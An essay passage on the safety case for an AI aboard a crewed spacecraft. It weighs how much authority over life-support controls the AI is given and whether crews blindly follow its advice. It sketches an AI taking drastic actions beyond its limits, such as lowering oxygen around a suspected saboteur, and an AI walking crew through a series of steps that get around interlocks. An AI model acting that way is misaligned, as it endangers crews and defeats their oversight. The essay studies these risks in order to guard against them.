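The harder case is a fault nobody anticipated, on a ship whose crew are unconscious. An AI might work out a new way to route air through damaged equipment, which no fixed device could do. The owner could let the AI start equipment on a set list, such as a spare scrubber or a fan, with a safety filter to keep each command within limits. That would cover many emergencies, but if saving the crew required an action outside the list, the AI would have to let them die.

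Whether wider authority would save more lives depends on how often such emergencies occur. If one mission in 100,000 has one and the AI could rescue half of those crews, wider authority would save one crew in every 200,000 missions. The authority would be worth granting only if the AI misused it and killed a crew less often than that. Showing this would take about 600,000 simulated missions without a single such death, and the simulations would have to include convincing false evidence that the crew had passed out.

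### People may simply obey

If an AI adviser has been right for months, the crew may follow its next suggestion without checking, and keeping the AI away from the controls then protects them very little.

For example, an AI might give potentially lethal advice on 1 voyage in 1,000, and the crew might follow it nine times out of ten. People would face a lethal action on 9 voyages in 10,000, so cutting the cable would remove only a tenth of the risk. If the crew always checked with a portable meter that exposed 99% of the bad advice, the rate would fall to 9 in a million. Without the meter, an interlock that failed once in 1,000 attempts would reduce the rate to 9 in 10 million, and it wouldn't rely on anyone's attention.

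This objection succeeds against the top claim as first worded, because words on a screen are an output too. The case needs another sub-claim:

- Claim 5: No single action that a crew member takes on the AI's advice can make an occupied space unlivable.

The evidence for this claim would be interlocks and inhibits that stop a person as well as a computer. The claim would fail if one movement of a lever could flood an occupied room. Much of it should already hold for a spacecraft that meets NASA's rules, because the design has to survive operator errors, whatever prompted them.

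An instructor could test how readily a crew obeys the AI by putting false advice on its screen during drills and recording what people do. But even if nobody followed the advice in 30 drills, the crew could still obey bad advice as much as 10% of the time, and sailors who know about the drills may be more careful than usual.

Claim 5 does not cover a series of actions. An AI could recommend bypassing an interlock for maintenance, an hour later report that the compartment is empty, and then advise testing the gas system. Each step might look reasonable to the person carrying it out. One protection is to require a second person, who has not seen the AI's advice, to approve every bypass and inspect the compartment. But if both people trust the AI, they could still skip the inspection.

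The safety case could make the crew too trusting. Sailors who hear that the AI "cannot hurt anyone" may question its recommendations less, so their training should explain that the claim means only that the AI has no wired connection to the life-support controls, and that its advice could still be harmful.

### An AI that means well

The remaining objection is that separation could stop an AI from saving lives. The AI might detect a fire but be unable to cut off the oxygen, or identify someone about to sabotage the reactor but be unable to confine them.

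Cutting off the oxygen supply is fairly safe, but often does little to the fire. A 100 m³ cabin of ordinary air contains about 28 kg of oxygen, and four people use only about 140 grams an hour. Closing the supply valve leaves nearly all of that oxygen for the fire. Closing it helps greatly if a leaking oxygen pipe is feeding the flames, but a fixed device can close the valve when the flow is too high, without an AI.

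Removing the oxygen already in the cabin would fight the fire more effectively, but it would suffocate anyone without breathing equipment. The AI would first have to confirm that everyone had left or put on a mask. A person should check this and make the decision, because anyone overlooked would die.

Confining a dangerous person is harder to reject, because inaction could kill the whole crew. Suppose that one voyage in 10,000 has a real saboteur, and that an AI recognises 99% of saboteurs but also accuses an innocent person on 1% of ordinary voyages. Over 10,000 voyages, it would accuse about 100 innocent people and one guilty one. If it lowered the oxygen around each of them and this killed one in ten, about ten innocent people would die.

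On a ship with a crew of four, those ten deaths are more than the sabotage could cause. With a crew of 100, an AI that controls the air might save about 100 lives and cause ten deaths, so rarity alone does not defeat the objection. But an AI without that control could still warn the captain. If warnings stopped nine saboteurs in ten, control of the air would save only about ten additional lives, no more than the number of deaths it caused.

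These numbers are invented, and different ones would favour intervention. An AI could also reduce false accusations by acting only when nobody answered its warning. But it would then use its most dangerous power when nobody could correct it, and an attacker could create that situation by cutting the intercom.

The better reply is that the controls work the same way whatever the motive. If a well-meaning AI can close a valve, it can also close it by mistake, and so can an intruder who has taken over the AI. Somebody who wanted a crew member dead would only have to make that person look like a saboteur to the AI.

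Locking a door is less drastic than making the air unsafe, but it can trap a person in smoke. If a ship needs a way to confine people, the captain should order the confinement and someone should stay in contact with the prisoner. The AI can report what it has seen, with the recordings, to more than one officer in case the captain is the danger.

Even so, there could be a voyage on which the AI is right, nobody listens and people die whom it could have saved.

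### The claim after the objections

The objection that the crew may rely too much on the AI's advice narrows the safety claim most. The claim is now only that, while anyone is aboard, no command, file or power request from the embedded AI can make an occupied space unlivable, and neither can any single action that a crew member takes on its advice. It does not cover a series of actions that the AI persuades the crew to take.

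If a ship lets the AI start or adjust must-work equipment in case the crew is unconscious, claim 2 becomes narrower. The evidence for it must then be a verified filter on the AI's commands rather than the absence of a cable to that equipment. A filter is harder to check and covers only the hazards its designers thought of.

Human error does not change the wording of the claim, but it limits what an owner can conclude from it. The owner cannot conclude that people are safer than AI, or that an AI should be kept from making routine adjustments within fixed limits.

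Keeping the AI away from life-support controls could lead to deaths that a well-meant intervention might have prevented. This objection does not refute the safety case's claim, but the owner should state the risk in the safety case so that the people who approve it and the crew who sail under it know what they are accepting.
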